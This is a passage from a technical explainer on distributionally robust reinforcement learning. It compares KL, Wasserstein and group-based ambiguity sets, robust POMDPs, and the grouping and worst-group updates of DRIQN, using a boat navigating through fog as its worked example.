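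Real disturbances are often linked across locations. A current that runs stronger than expected pushes a boat off course over a wide area, but a rectangular set allows the current to be strong where it does harm and weak everywhere else. A rectangular set also renews the adversary's budget at every step, whereas the adversary in Chow and colleagues' account of CVaR has one budget for the whole trip. Rectangular sets can therefore be much more pessimistic.

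If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the inner minimum has a convenient form. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DR-SAC*, use the identity

$$\min_{p:\, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_0) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_{p}[V] \;=\; \sup_{\beta \ge 0} \Big\{ -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{-V/\beta}\big] - \beta\rho \Big\},$$

where $p_0$ is the nominal distribution and $V$ the value of the next state. The left side searches over all distributions in the ball, while the right side, known as the dual, searches over a single number $\beta$ and needs only the nominal distribution.

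Suppose that a move beside a whirlpool normally leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to one worth −50 with probability 0.1, for a mean of 4. At a radius of 0.154, the best $\beta$ is about 44 and the formula gives a value of −8, because the worst distribution in the ball, which the adversary can choose at every step, raises the chance of the bad outcome from 10% to 30%. At a radius of 1, that chance rises to 69% and the value falls to about −31.

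Cui and colleagues prove that repeated robust updates converge for a fixed policy, and that alternating these updates with policy improvements leads to the best robust policy. The proofs assume a finite number of actions and exact updates, so they do not extend to training with neural networks.

### Deep learning with a KL ball

An ordinary Q-learning target needs only one recorded next state, because the errors of many such targets average out. The errors don't average out with the KL dual, because its expectation is inside a logarithm. With a single next state $s'$, the expression in braces becomes $V(s') - \beta\rho$. Its maximum is $V(s')$, at $\beta = 0$, so the target gives no protection against other distributions.

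DR-SAC, the method of Cui and colleagues, avoids this by training a generative network on recorded transitions and drawing several artificial next states from it for each state and action. The method builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains one network to estimate values and another to choose continuous actions, such as an exact throttle setting. DR-SAC also uses a network to predict $\beta$ instead of searching for it separately each time, which cut training on a pendulum task from 260 minutes to 4.7. On three other tasks, DR-SAC took 2 to 2.5 times as long to train as SAC.

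DR-SAC earned up to 9.8 times as much reward as SAC under perturbation, in a test where a simulated lunar lander's engines lost 30% of their power, which is a change in dynamics. The ratio is so large mainly because SAC's reward had collapsed. The lander averaged 240 with normal engines, so unless it did better with weak ones, SAC earned less than about 25. With a 20% change in engine power, DR-SAC still averaged 240, while every other method fell below 180.

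Cui and colleagues added noise to the observations in three tasks:

- On a pole-balancing task, DR-SAC earned over 75% more than SAC when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.3.
- On a two-jointed robot arm, it did best at every noise level, although the test left four of the arm's readings clean.
- On the pendulum, it did best under noise with occasional very large errors.

These results are encouraging for navigation, but the choice of radius favours DR-SAC. Cui and colleagues tried several radii on each task and kept the most robust one, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.75. A boat's designer can't tune the radius on future weather in this way. On three tasks, they also gave the same value to RFQI, a competing robust method, although RFQI measures the difference between distributions in another way.

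Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the radius during training. Their method, DR-SPCRL, starts with a small ball and enlarges it as the agent learns. The dual provides the signal for this. Its slope with respect to $\rho$ is $-\beta$, so $\beta$ measures how much value the agent would lose if the radius grew slightly. The update is

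$$\rho_{t+1} = \rho_t - \eta\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar\beta + 2k\,(\rho_t - \rho_{\max})\right),$$

where $\bar\beta$ is the average $\beta$ over a batch, $\eta$ is a step size and $k$ sets the strength of the pull towards the target radius $\rho_{\max}$. A high $\bar\beta$ holds the radius back. The two terms cancel where

$$\rho_{\max} - \rho = \frac{\gamma \bar\beta}{2k(1-\gamma)},$$

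so training can settle at a smaller radius than the designer asked for.

Satheesh and colleagues tested four simulated walking or running robots, using SAC, DDPG and PPO (a popular method that adjusts the policy directly) as base algorithms. They tested observation noise, random actions and altered physics separately. The table gives some average returns under observation noise, where every reading received a Gaussian error with the stated standard deviation.

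| Robot, base algorithm and noise | Not robust | Fixed large radius | Adaptive radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO, 0.1 | 465 | 39 | 831 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO, 0.5 | 175 | 34 | 546 |
| Walker2d, SAC, 0.2 | 274 | 344 | 1,445 |
| Walker2d, SAC, 0.5 | 151 | 172 | 108 |
| Hopper, SAC, 0.5 | 59 | 67 | 48 |

The adaptive version usually did better, and across all three kinds of perturbation it ranked first or second in 154 of 180 settings. It did worse than plain SAC on two robots at the highest noise level. Each average comes from only five training runs, and the uncertainty is large. On Hopper, the adaptive version's 95% interval is 831 ± 365, which overlaps with plain PPO's 465 ± 233.

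A fixed large radius hurt performance badly on the Hopper. A ball around the transitions is supposed to help when the robot's physics change, but even when the test changed only the physics, by at most 10%, the agent scored 529, compared with 1,083 for plain PPO. The adversary was apparently so strong that the agent never learned to hop well.

The reason the adaptive radius helps is less clear. Like the reweighting behind CVaR, a KL ball cannot add outcomes to which the nominal model gives zero probability. If the nominal model is deterministic, the ball contains only that model, whatever its radius. Satheesh and colleagues describe their simulator's nominal dynamics as deterministic, and they credit part of the improvement to better exploration during training. Their results show that the method can produce policies that tolerate noisy readings, without establishing that its ambiguity set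 contains the noise.

### Wasserstein and Sinkhorn balls

The Wasserstein distance can reach outcomes that the nominal model rules out. It treats probability as a pile of sand and measures the least average distance that the sand has to travel to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W(p, p_0) = \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y) \sim \pi}\big[d(X,Y)\big],$$

where $d$ is the distance between two states and $\pi$ is a plan for moving the probability, with $p_0$ as its starting distribution and $p$ as its final one. Suppose that the nominal model puts the boat exactly 5 metres from a rock after its next move. A Wasserstein ball with a radius of 0.5 metres contains the case where the boat always ends up half a metre closer. It also contains the case where the boat hits the rock one time in ten, since moving a tenth of the probability by 5 metres costs 0.5. No KL ball around that model contains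 either case.

The radius has a physical unit here, which makes it easier to choose. The computation is harder. The dual is

$$\min_{p:\, W(p,p_0) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_p[V] = \sup_{\beta \ge 0} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_0}\Big[\inf_{y} \big(V(y) + \beta\, d(x,y)\big)\Big] - \beta\rho \Big\},$$

and it requires a search around every nominal outcome $x$ for a nearby state $y$ with a low value. When $V$ is a neural network, that search can be slow and can stop at a poor solution.

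Alptürk and Renganathan applied Wasserstein robustness to deep Q-learning for robot path planning in 2022. Neufeld and Sester, in *Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty*, developed a Q-learning algorithm for Wasserstein balls and proved that it converges. Lu, Sester and Zhang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning*, moved to continuous states, using the Sinkhorn distance to make the problem smoother. This distance adds a penalty to the transport cost:

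$$W_\lambda(p, p_0) = \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[d(X,Y)\big] + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, p_0 \otimes p\big),$$

where $p_0 \otimes p$ is the plan that pairs starting and final states at random. The penalty discourages plans that move probability to a few isolated points. In the dual, a smooth average that gives low-value states more weight replaces the search for the single worst $y$, and a computer can estimate this average from samples.

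Lu and colleagues use the result to change the loss of a deep Q-network, which keeps its discrete actions. They prove that the robust Bellman equation holds for Sinkhorn balls and that solutions exist when the state space is compact (roughly, closed and bounded). *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* applies the method to a toy problem and two tasks in managing a portfolio of US shares, so it provides no evidence about robots or noisy sensors.

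### Why transition balls can miss sensor noise

In a robust Markov decision process, the adversary may push a boat somewhere bad, but the policy then receives the boat's exact position and can correct its course. Fog can cause false sensor readings without changing how the boat moves, so the policy may act on one even when the boat is where the nominal model predicted.

Zhang and colleagues treat the noisy reading as the state. One could then place a ball around the probabilities of the next reading, but a change in sensor noise also changes the expected rewards. In the earlier example, going ahead after a "clear" reading has an expected reward of 4 in clear weather and −8 in fog, because the sensor misses more obstacles in fog. Cui and colleagues assume that the reward function stays the same and vary only the transitions. In this example, a ball around the transition probabilities alone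 would leave the value of going ahead at 4, however large its radius.

A second difficulty is that the implications of a "clear" reading depend on the boat's earlier readings and route, so no single table of transition probabilities between readings is correct for every policy. A change in the sensor also alters many entries of that table at once, which conflicts with rectangularity.

A robust POMDP handles the problem directly. It keeps the true state hidden and lets the policy $\pi$ choose each action from the whole history of readings and actions. If $\mathcal{N}$ is a set of plausible observation models, the aim is

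$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{N \in \mathcal{N}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi, N}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

The set of noise models might contain every Gaussian range error with a standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.5 metres, or models biased towards short distances, like the bias Li and colleagues measured in fog. Bovy and colleagues define their models with uncertain transitions, but they show that uncertain observations fit the same framework. A designer can make the latest reading part of the state and keep the rest of the state hidden. Sets of transition models can therefore represent sensor noise, provided the policy has no access to the true state.

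### Stickiness

In the formula above, nature, the imaginary opponent, chooses one observation model for the whole trip. Bovy and colleagues call this full stickiness. Under zero stickiness, nature can choose a new model at every step. They illustrate the difference with a delivery drone. A dented rotor blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, which calls for full stickiness. Wind changes during the flight, which calls for zero stickiness. Under partial stickiness, nature can delay making a permanent choice but must eventually make one.

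In a rectangular robust Markov decision process with finite or discounted trips, full and zero stickiness give the same value. The agent sees the state and needs no memory, so nature gains nothing by changing its choice. When states are hidden, the agent uses memory, and nature can exploit that. Bovy and colleagues construct a small example in which the best guaranteed value is 66⅔ under full stickiness and 65½ under zero stickiness.

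The gap can be much wider. Suppose a boat has to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and it has two sensors. One always shows the correct side, while the other has failed and is right only half the time. The boat has no initial information about which sensor has failed. On the way, it tests each sensor five times against a known landmark.

If the same sensor stays broken throughout the trip, it makes at least one mistake in the tests with probability $1 - (1/2)^5$, or about 97%. The boat then follows the other sensor. If the broken sensor makes no mistakes in the tests, the boat follows both sensors when they agree and picks one at random when they disagree, which gives the correct side 75% of the time. Overall, the boat chooses the correct side in more than 99% of trips.

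If nature can switch the fault to the other sensor after the tests, the tests are worthless and the boat can guarantee only 75%. A boat that acts only on its current readings gets 75% whether or not the fault can switch, because it keeps no record of the tests.

Zhang and colleagues assume that noise stays the same throughout an episode, which corresponds to full stickiness within each trip. This is the more favourable assumption for the boat, but a policy needs memory to benefit from it. A sensor that fails midway and stays broken is closer to partial stickiness, and gusty rain or passing fog banks may need to be modelled with zero stickiness.

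Published algorithms do not always match the problem stated in the paper. Of the six earlier methods for robust POMDPs that Bovy and colleagues classify, four use zero stickiness and two use full stickiness. One of the four, by Saghafian, assumes a single fixed but unknown model, yet its algorithm lets nature change the model at every step. This mismatch is conservative, because giving nature more freedom can lower the guaranteed value but never raise it.

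The value an agent can guarantee also depends on whether nature chooses before or after seeing the agent's action. In another small example from Bovy and colleagues, the agent can guarantee 150 if nature chooses before, but only 30 if nature chooses after. Fog doesn't change in response to a boat's turns, so a model of fog should normally let nature choose first.

Bovy and colleagues prove that an optimal policy exists when a trip has a fixed number of steps, but they leave open whether the game has an equilibrium for discounted trips of unlimited length. Their theory also assumes finitely many states, actions and observations. A LiDAR scan has far too many possible values for an exact solution, which is one reason to look for simpler sets.

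### Finite groups

The simplest set comes from a list of known conditions. Let $P_1, \dots, P_G$ be the distributions of transitions under $G$ conditions, such as clear weather, rain and fog. Group DRO uses every mixture of them:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^{G} w_g P_g \;:\; w_g \ge 0, \; \sum_{g=1}^{G} w_g = 1 \Big\}.$$

The expected loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. The worst mixture therefore puts all its weight on one group:

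$$\max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{T \sim q}\big[\ell(\theta;T)\big] = \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;T)\big].$$

This set covers any change in how often each condition occurs. A network with a loss of 2 in clear weather and 3 in fog has an average loss between 2 and 3, however often fog occurs. The designer doesn't need to choose a radius or forecast the weather, but does need recordings from each condition and a way to sort them into groups.

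The boat may also meet conditions that are not on the list. For example, the sensor that errs in 10% of readings in clear weather and 30% in fog might err in 20% in a light mist. For a single reading, mist looks the same as an even mixture of clear weather and fog, so going ahead after a "clear" reading in mist is worth −2, the average of 4 in clear weather and −8 in fog.

With two readings of the same obstacle, the mixture no longer matches mist exactly. The readings disagree 32% of the time in mist but 30% of the time in the mixture, because every trip in the mixture is either entirely clear or entirely foggy. The difference is small here, so a policy that copes with both extremes will probably cope with mist. Denser fog with an error rate of 40% lies outside the set, and going ahead is then worth −14, less than in any training group.

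Groups can also capture features of sensor noise that a radius around the transitions would miss, because each group's recordings contain the real errors. If fog shortens the measured distance to dark objects, the foggy group's recordings include that bias without an explicit model of it. Using more and narrower groups represents the conditions better but leaves fewer transitions in each, which makes the estimate of each group's loss less reliable.

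### Guarding against a wrong estimate of the group

Group DRO does not use the boat's own evidence about the weather, although repeated readings can reveal it.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables*, give the agent an estimate of its current group and guard against errors in it. Their model, GDR-MDP, first draws a hidden group $z$ for each episode and then draws a task $m$ from that group. The agent keeps a belief $b$, a probability for each group, which starts out uniform and changes after each step by Bayes' rule. The policy acts on both the state and the belief. The value of a state is

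$$V(b,s) = \max_{\pi} \; \min_{\hat b \in \mathcal{C}_b} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \hat b}\; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mu_z}\big[\, r + \gamma V(b', s') \,\big],$$

where $\mu_z$ gives the probabilities of tasks within group $z$, $b'$ is the updated belief, and $\mathcal{C}_b$ contains the beliefs near $b$. In the version that Xu and colleagues train, the probability of each group can differ from the agent's estimate by at most a fixed amount.

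In the fog example, suppose the boat starts with even odds of clear weather and fog, then scans six earlier obstacles twice each and gets matching readings every time. Two readings match with a probability of 82% in clear weather and 58% in fog, so after six matching pairs the probability of fog drops from 50% to about 11%. Going ahead after a "clear" reading is now worth $4 - 12 \times 0.11$, or about 2.7.

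If the adversary can shift the belief by 0.2, the probability of fog rises to 31% and the value falls to about 0.3, so the boat still goes ahead. With a shift of 0.25, the value is about −0.3 and the boat waits. Group DRO applied to these values would use the value in fog, −8, and the boat would always wait, no matter how many readings agreed.

Xu and colleagues also compare their set with one that shifts the belief over individual tasks instead of groups. For the same size of shift, their set never gives a lower guaranteed value. Any increase in the guarantee comes partly from a weaker adversary, which can shift only whole groups and so cannot single out the worst task within a group. Their set suits problems in which the tasks within each group are alike.

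For deep Q-learning, Xu and colleagues store the belief with each transition in the replay buffer. To compute the training target, the algorithm searches for a nearby belief that lowers the value of the next state. They tested versions of the method on a lunar lander with normal or reversed engine controls, a running robot with one of six joints disabled, and a football game with different types of player. They then corrupted the belief by making the Bayesian updates inaccurate.

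On the running robot and in football, the method withstood these errors better than all the other methods tested. On the lander, it beat an agent trained with exact knowledge of the group only when the belief was very noisy, and a robust agent without groups only when the belief was less noisy. On the running robot, allowing shifts of up to 0.2 improved robustness, but shifts of 0.25 or more made training unstable. A comparison agent trained against disturbed states, which are closer to sensor noise, failed to learn any of the three tasks.

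The groups in these tests differ in their dynamics, and the errors affect the belief rather than the sensors. A boat could use weather conditions as its groups and infer them from the scatter of its readings, but Xu and colleagues did not test this. In their theory, the adversary can also distort the belief differently at every step. A badly calibrated weather estimate is more likely to err in the same direction throughout a trip, so the theory may assume a worse case than the boat would face.

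### Coverage, cost and required knowledge

The sets differ in what they cover and in how much a designer has to know before training starts.

| Ambiguity set | What it covers | Cost in ordinary conditions | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL ball around transitions | New probabilities for outcomes that the nominal model allows | Grows with the radius; can ruin training if the radius is large | A nominal model or data from it, and a radius |
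| Wasserstein or Sinkhorn ball around transitions | Outcomes near the nominal ones, including new ones | Grows with the radius | As above, plus a distance between states |
| Set of observation models | Every error pattern in the set | Lower if the noise is steady and the policy has memory | A model of the sensor errors, and how long each pattern lasts |
| Finite groups | Any mixture of the listed conditions | High if the best action differs between conditions and the policy cannot tell them apart | Data from every condition, sorted into groups |
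| Beliefs near the agent's estimate | Moderate errors in identifying the group | Low when the estimate is confident and the allowed error is small | Groups, a way to infer them from readings, and the size of the allowed error |

The performance lost to caution depends on the task as much as on the set. In the fog example, the only cautious choice is to wait, so the loss in clear weather is the same whether the caution comes from a KL ball or a foggy group. If slowing down slightly were enough to make the boat safe in fog, the same sets would reduce performance much less.

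If an operator has recordings from clear weather, rain and fog, finite groups require the least modelling, and they include the sensor errors that transition balls can miss. They do not guard against a fault that nobody has recorded, such as a cracked lens. An observation model can include that fault before it occurs, but someone has to anticipate it and estimate how the damaged sensor would behave.

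## Grouping replay data by noise condition

Finite groups are useful only if the agent can sort its experience into them. DRIQN does this in the replay buffer by assuming that each episode has one noise pattern. Every transition from a foggy trip therefore belongs to the fog group, and the buffer gradually fills with $J$ groups.

An ordinary agent stores the transition $(x, a, r, x')$ without its noise condition. Group sampling also needs the number $g$ of that condition, so the stored transition becomes

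$$T = (x, a, r, x', g).$$

At each update, Zhang and colleagues draw a separate sample from each group and compute its mean loss,

$$f_j(\theta) = \frac{1}{c_j} \sum_{k=1}^{c_j} \mathcal{L}_{\text{IQN}}(T_{jk}),$$

where $T_{jk}$ is the $k$-th transition from group $j$ and $c_j$ is the number of transitions in the sample. Training tries to lower the largest of the $J$ means.

The grouped formulation is derived from a more general problem in which every transition in the replay buffer has its own weight. An adversary choosing these weights might put most of the weight on a few transitions with very large losses, such as those with false echoes. Grouping leaves only $J$ weights, one per group, and averaging within a group reduces the effect of any single bad reading. The main experiments use Gaussian and Poisson noise, which gives two groups if each kind of noise has its own group. A further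 test adds sudden extreme readings and partial sensor failures.

### What equal sampling changes

Suppose the buffer holds 100,000 transitions, 90% from calm trips and 10% from fog, and the agent trains on batches of 64. Uniform sampling draws 6.4 fog transitions per batch on average, and about 4% of batches contain two or fewer. Equal group sampling always draws 32 fog transitions. In the table, we assume individual losses have a standard deviation of 4 in both groups.

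| | Uniform sampling | Equal group sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Calm transitions per batch | about 58 | 32 |
| Fog transitions per batch | about 6 | 32 |
| Standard error of the mean calm loss | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Standard error of the mean fog loss | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Average updates between draws of the same calm transition | 1,560 | 2,810 |
| Average updates between draws of the same fog transition | 1,560 | 310 |

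The estimate of the fog loss becomes more than twice as precise, and the estimate of the calm loss becomes slightly less precise. The agent also reuses each fog transition five times as often.

Averaging the loss over the balanced batch would raise fog's weight from 10% to 50%, which alone can change the result. Of the two networks compared earlier, the first has losses of 1 and 6 and the second has losses of 2 and 3. Their balanced averages are 3.5 and 2.5, so plain averaging now selects the second network, as worst-case training does. Equal sampling may therefore account for part of DRIQN's benefit. Zhang and colleagues compare DRIQN with ordinary IQN, but not with IQN trained on balanced batches.

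Results from parcel sorting suggest that focusing on the worst group helps much more than sampling the groups evenly. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping*, Liu, Iloglu and colleagues (2025) trained a DQN to assign chutes to destinations in simulated Amazon warehouses, with groups that represent different patterns of package arrivals. In a small simulation with nine groups, 2.16% of packages missed their chute and had to go round again under ordinary training, compared with 1.56% when training used a random group at each step and 0.56% when it used the group with the worst predicted reward. Unlike DRIQN, the method puts the worst group's expected reward into the training target, because a policy with a low worst-case TD loss does not necessarily act well under the worst rewards.

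DRIQN's experiments may also provide little evidence about rare conditions. Zhang and colleagues assume that all noise types are equally likely. If their simulator follows that assumption, the groups are already similar in size, and equal sampling changes much less than it would with 10% fog. The groups would still be somewhat unequal because trips that end in early collisions add few transitions.

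Uniform sampling within a group preserves the proportions of lucky and unlucky outcomes. Prioritised replay favours transitions with large errors, so it can over-select chance outcomes. *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* (2026) shows this for transitions that share a state and action.

### Where the labels come from

Zhang and colleagues describe the groups as "unlabeled transition data clusters", but computing $f_j$ requires knowing which transitions belong to group $j$. The main text of their paper gives no procedure for finding the clusters. In a simulation the problem is easy to solve, because the program that adds the noise can store the noise type with each transition. Liu, Iloglu and colleagues store a group number with each transition. For their larger simulation, they form 21 groups from the week numbers in four years of arrival data.

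A boat at sea could use weather reports or signals of sensor health, such as the share of laser pulses that return no echo. These signals have several weaknesses:

- Nobody may have recorded them. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System*, give rainfall in ecological studies as an example of a condition that can go unrecorded.
- Weather is only a rough guide to noise. At the same fog density, a LiDAR can detect a bright traffic sign but report a false distance to a dark board.
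- A health monitor can fail along with the sensor, as allegedly happened in Tesla's driving software.

In their later work on PAIQN, Zhang and colleagues raise a similar concern about planners that adjust their caution based on sensor signals, because those signals may give incomplete evidence of hazards. PAIQN does not use noise groups.

### Clustering on prediction errors

Clustering needs no extra sensors. DynaInfer, the method of Liu, He and colleagues, finds groups of trajectories from the errors of several prediction networks, which share some of their parameters:

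1. Assign each trajectory to the network that predicts it with the smallest error.
2. Retrain the networks on the trajectories assigned to them.
3. Repeat until the assignments settle.

In tests on simulated predator–prey populations, chemical reactions and fluid flow, the method recovered the true groups. With one of the base models, the test error on the predator–prey task was about 0.074 when all trajectories formed one group and 0.00008 with inferred labels, close to the 0.00007 with true labels. The method worked best when the assumed number of groups was correct, and assuming too many groups hurt less than assuming too few.

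Those groups differ in how the system moves, which makes them easier to separate than noise conditions. If clear weather and fog both produce range errors that average zero, but fog's errors are larger, the best prediction of the next reading is the same in both conditions. All the networks would learn the same function, so the smallest error would not identify the group.

A designer could instead compare the size of the errors. Let $e_{it}$ be the prediction error at step $t$ of trip $i$, which has $n_i$ steps, and let $\sigma_g$ be the spread of the errors in group $g$. For Gaussian errors, the most likely group is the one that minimises

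$$n_i \log \sigma_g + \sum_{t} \frac{e_{it}^2}{2\sigma_g^2}.$$

Whole trips are much easier to label by noise condition than single transitions. If errors have a spread of 0.1 metres in clear weather and 0.3 metres in fog, and both conditions are equally common, a single error of 0.2 metres gives a 66% probability of fog. Fifty independent errors from one trip determine the spread to within about 10%, which is easily precise enough to tell fog from clear weather.

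The boat has no access to the true distances, however, so it has to predict each scan from earlier scans and its own motion. An unseen current can make those predictions wrong even when the sensor works perfectly. Clustering by TD errors would be worse, because they vary widely near a whirlpool even in clear weather and change as the policy learns.

Similar clustering exists in reinforcement learning. TMCL, a 2020 method by Seo and colleagues, groups environments by training several prediction functions, and it has to choose the right one for each new environment. Guo, Gong and Tao (2022), in *A Relational Intervention Approach for Unsupervised Dynamics Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, consider this hard to use when conditions keep changing, and they train a single function instead. Their method summarises a short stretch of past states and actions as a vector $z$. It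 trains vectors from the same trajectory to be similar, then looks for different trajectories that come from the same environment. To compare two vectors, it holds the state and action fixed and computes

$$\mathbb{E}[s' \mid s, a, z_1] - \mathbb{E}[s' \mid s, a, z_2].$$

A small difference suggests that the environments are the same. In simulated control tasks, clustering by this difference performed about as well as clustering with the true labels. But the formula compares only means, so it can't distinguish two kinds of sensor noise with the same average and different spreads. Fog that shortens measured distances would be easier to detect because it shifts the mean.

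### Inferring groups from success or from a few labels

An agent can also group its experience by how well it performs. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang et al., 2026) groups mathematics problems by how often at least one of a language model's eight attempts succeeds. Giving more weight to the hard groups during training improved this success rate by an average of 10.6% relative to standard training.

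For a boat, grouping by success rate would mix different causes of failure. A narrow channel in clear weather and open water in fog could have the same success rate and fall in the same group, and protecting against that group's average loss would not guarantee protection against fog. The approach also needs repeated attempts at the same task, which are easier to get in a simulator than at sea.

Some supervised learning methods need few group labels or none. In tests, *BARACK* (2022) used a small number of group labels and beat methods trained without any. An operator might label twenty trips by hand and train a classifier to label the rest. If none of the twenty trips includes heavy rain, though, the classifier is unlikely to recognise it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) replaces definite labels with probabilities, so a trip with a 70% chance of fog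 could count partly towards the fog group and partly towards another. This limits the harm from uncertain labels if the probabilities are accurate.

Group labels can also help outside training. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) tested a robust method that needs no groups, and the method beat average-case training on the worst group in both tasks. Using group labels only on validation data, to tune settings and decide when to stop, made even average-case training more robust.

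No method can recover groups from the data alone in every case. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove this in *ZIN* for methods that look for relationships shared by all environments. Without known environments, such methods need extra assumptions or information. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) explains that this is because different sets of environments can mix into identical training data.

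For example, shuffled single readings from the boat's sensor on misty trips look the same as an even mixture of readings from clear and foggy trips. Yet the worst-case value of going ahead after a "clear" reading is −2 if every trip was misty and −8 if half were foggy. If the buffer also stored a trip number with each transition, repeated readings of known landmarks could distinguish these cases by revealing each trip's error rate.

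### Changing noise and wrong labels

If fog arrives halfway through a trip, a single label for the whole trip is wrong for half the transitions. If the true mean loss is 2 in clear weather and 6 in fog, and a quarter of the transitions in the fog group come from clear weather, the group's measured mean loss is 5. More labelling errors bring the group losses closer together. With completely random labels, every group has the same expected loss, and worst-group training offers no more protection than average-case training. In the predator–prey test of Liu, He and colleagues, random labels gave nearly the same error as putting all the data in one group.

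Labelling short stretches of a trip would reduce the problem, but each label would be based on fewer readings and might switch back and forth between groups. Panaganti and colleagues prevent this switching by moving a problem to a new group only when its success rate crosses the boundary by a set margin. The same rule would make a boat's labels more stable, but it would delay the response to a sudden squall.

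### Small and missing groups

Splitting a batch of 64 transitions among eight groups leaves eight in each. With the same standard deviation of 4, each group's mean loss then has a standard error of 1.4. If every group has a true loss of 3, the largest of the eight estimates is about 5 on average, and sampling error alone determines which group looks worst.

Averaging over batches helps. Panaganti and colleagues keep a moving average of each group's mean loss,

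$$S_j \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,S_j + \beta\,\bar{\ell}_j,$$

where $\bar{\ell}_j$ is the mean from the latest batch. With $\beta = 0.1$, the standard error in the example falls to about 0.3 and the largest estimate to about 3.5, as long as the true losses change slowly. This doesn't make up for a lack of variety. A thousand fog transitions from two trips still cover only two trips' worth of obstacles and fog.

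An unrecorded noise condition has no group. Liu, Iloglu and colleagues tested their warehouse policy on arrival patterns outside every mixture of its groups, and it still outperformed ordinary policies. That is encouraging, but an unfamiliar sensor fault may differ from recorded weather far more than one week's packages differ from another's. A designer could create a missing group by adding simulated noise to clear-weather readings in the buffer. However, the actions in that group would still come from a boat with clear readings, so the data might not include the dangerous positions that a boat with the fault would reach.

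### Old data and different places

The buffer also contains experience from earlier policies. Liu, Iloglu and colleagues warn that which groups perform poorly or have too little data can change as the policy changes, which makes group weights harder to adjust than in ordinary supervised learning.

If all groups share a buffer of 100,000 transitions that discards the oldest first, a fog-free period of 100,000 steps removes the fog group entirely. Giving each group its own buffer prevents this but keeps older data for rare conditions. With 50,000 transitions per group and fog in 10% of steps, the fog buffer covers the last 500,000 steps, while the calm buffer covers about 56,000. DRIQN trains for 1.5 million steps, so some of the fog data would come from when the boat's policy had had much less training.

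Groups may also differ in where the boat went. In *ConTraIRL* (2026), a study of learning from expert demonstrations, clustering on joint positions matched 95.6% of trajectories to the robot version that produced them. This worked because robots with different joint functions moved through different positions. For a boat, the same approach might separate harbours from open water, and that split could be mistaken for a difference in noise.

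Even with correct weather labels, a difference in loss between groups can come from location rather than noise. Suppose the mean loss is 5 in harbours and 2 in open water, whatever the weather. If 80% of foggy transitions and 20% of calm ones come from harbours, the fog group has a mean loss of 4.4 and the calm group 2.6, even though fog has no effect on loss. DRIQN's simulator reduces this risk by randomising the start and goal positions, but noise can still change the boat's route. At sea, an operator could group the data by both place and weather, but if 10% of the data were foggy, foggy open water would make up only 2% of the buffer.

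## Computing the worst-group update

DRIQN computes the mean loss on a batch from each of the $J$ noise groups, which gives $f_1(\theta), \dots, f_J(\theta)$. It then has to combine these losses into a single update to the network's parameters $\theta$. An update that lowers one group's loss can raise another's, so DRIQN needs a rule for weighing the groups against each other.

### From weighted transitions to the largest group loss

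Zhang and colleagues start with an adversary that gives each of the $n$ transitions in the replay buffer a weight $p_i$. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and training solves

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sup_{p} \; \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{IQN}}(T_i) - D(p, \mathbf{1}/n) \Big\}.$$

The penalty $D$ measures how far the weights are from equal weights, so the adversary pays for concentrating on a few transitions. With one weight per noise group, the inner problem becomes

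$$\sup_{p} \; \Big\{ \sum_{j=1}^{J} p_j f_j(\theta) - D(p, \mathbf{1}/J) \Big\}.$$

Zhang and colleagues then use their assumption of equally likely noise types to set every $p_j$ to $1/J$, which makes the penalty zero. From this they arrive at the objective that DRIQN uses:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{1 \le j \le J} f_j(\theta).$$

This last step does not follow. With every $p_j$ fixed at $1/J$, the sum is the average of the group losses, not their maximum. The maximum comes from dropping the penalty and leaving the weights free, as in standard group DRO, not from the assumption about noise types.

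Keeping the penalty would give a milder objective. Suppose the mean loss is 1.4 in fog and 1.0 in calm weather. If $D$ is the KL divergence, the adversary's best weights are proportional to $e^{f_j}$, or about 0.60 for fog and 0.40 for calm weather. The penalised worst case is then 1.22, only 0.02 above the average, compared with 1.4 without the penalty.

### Finding the step

The maximum of the group losses has a kink wherever two groups tie for the highest loss. The gradient comes from a different group on each side of the kink, so training that follows only the worst group can jump back and forth across it, lowering one loss and then the other.

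DRIQN instead looks for a step $\Delta$ that takes all the groups into account. For a short step, each loss is roughly linear:

$$f_j(\theta + \Delta) \approx f_j(\theta) + \nabla f_j(\theta) \cdot \Delta.$$

A linear function can fall without limit, so the method also needs a penalty on long steps. With half the squared length as the penalty, and $u$ as an upper limit on the predicted losses, the problem is

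$$\min_{\Delta,\, u} \; \tfrac12 \|\Delta\|^2 + u \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_j + \nabla f_j \cdot \Delta \le u \;\text{ for every } j.$$

The step has one entry per network parameter, so this problem is slow to solve directly. Its dual has only $J$ unknowns, and the derivation takes four steps.

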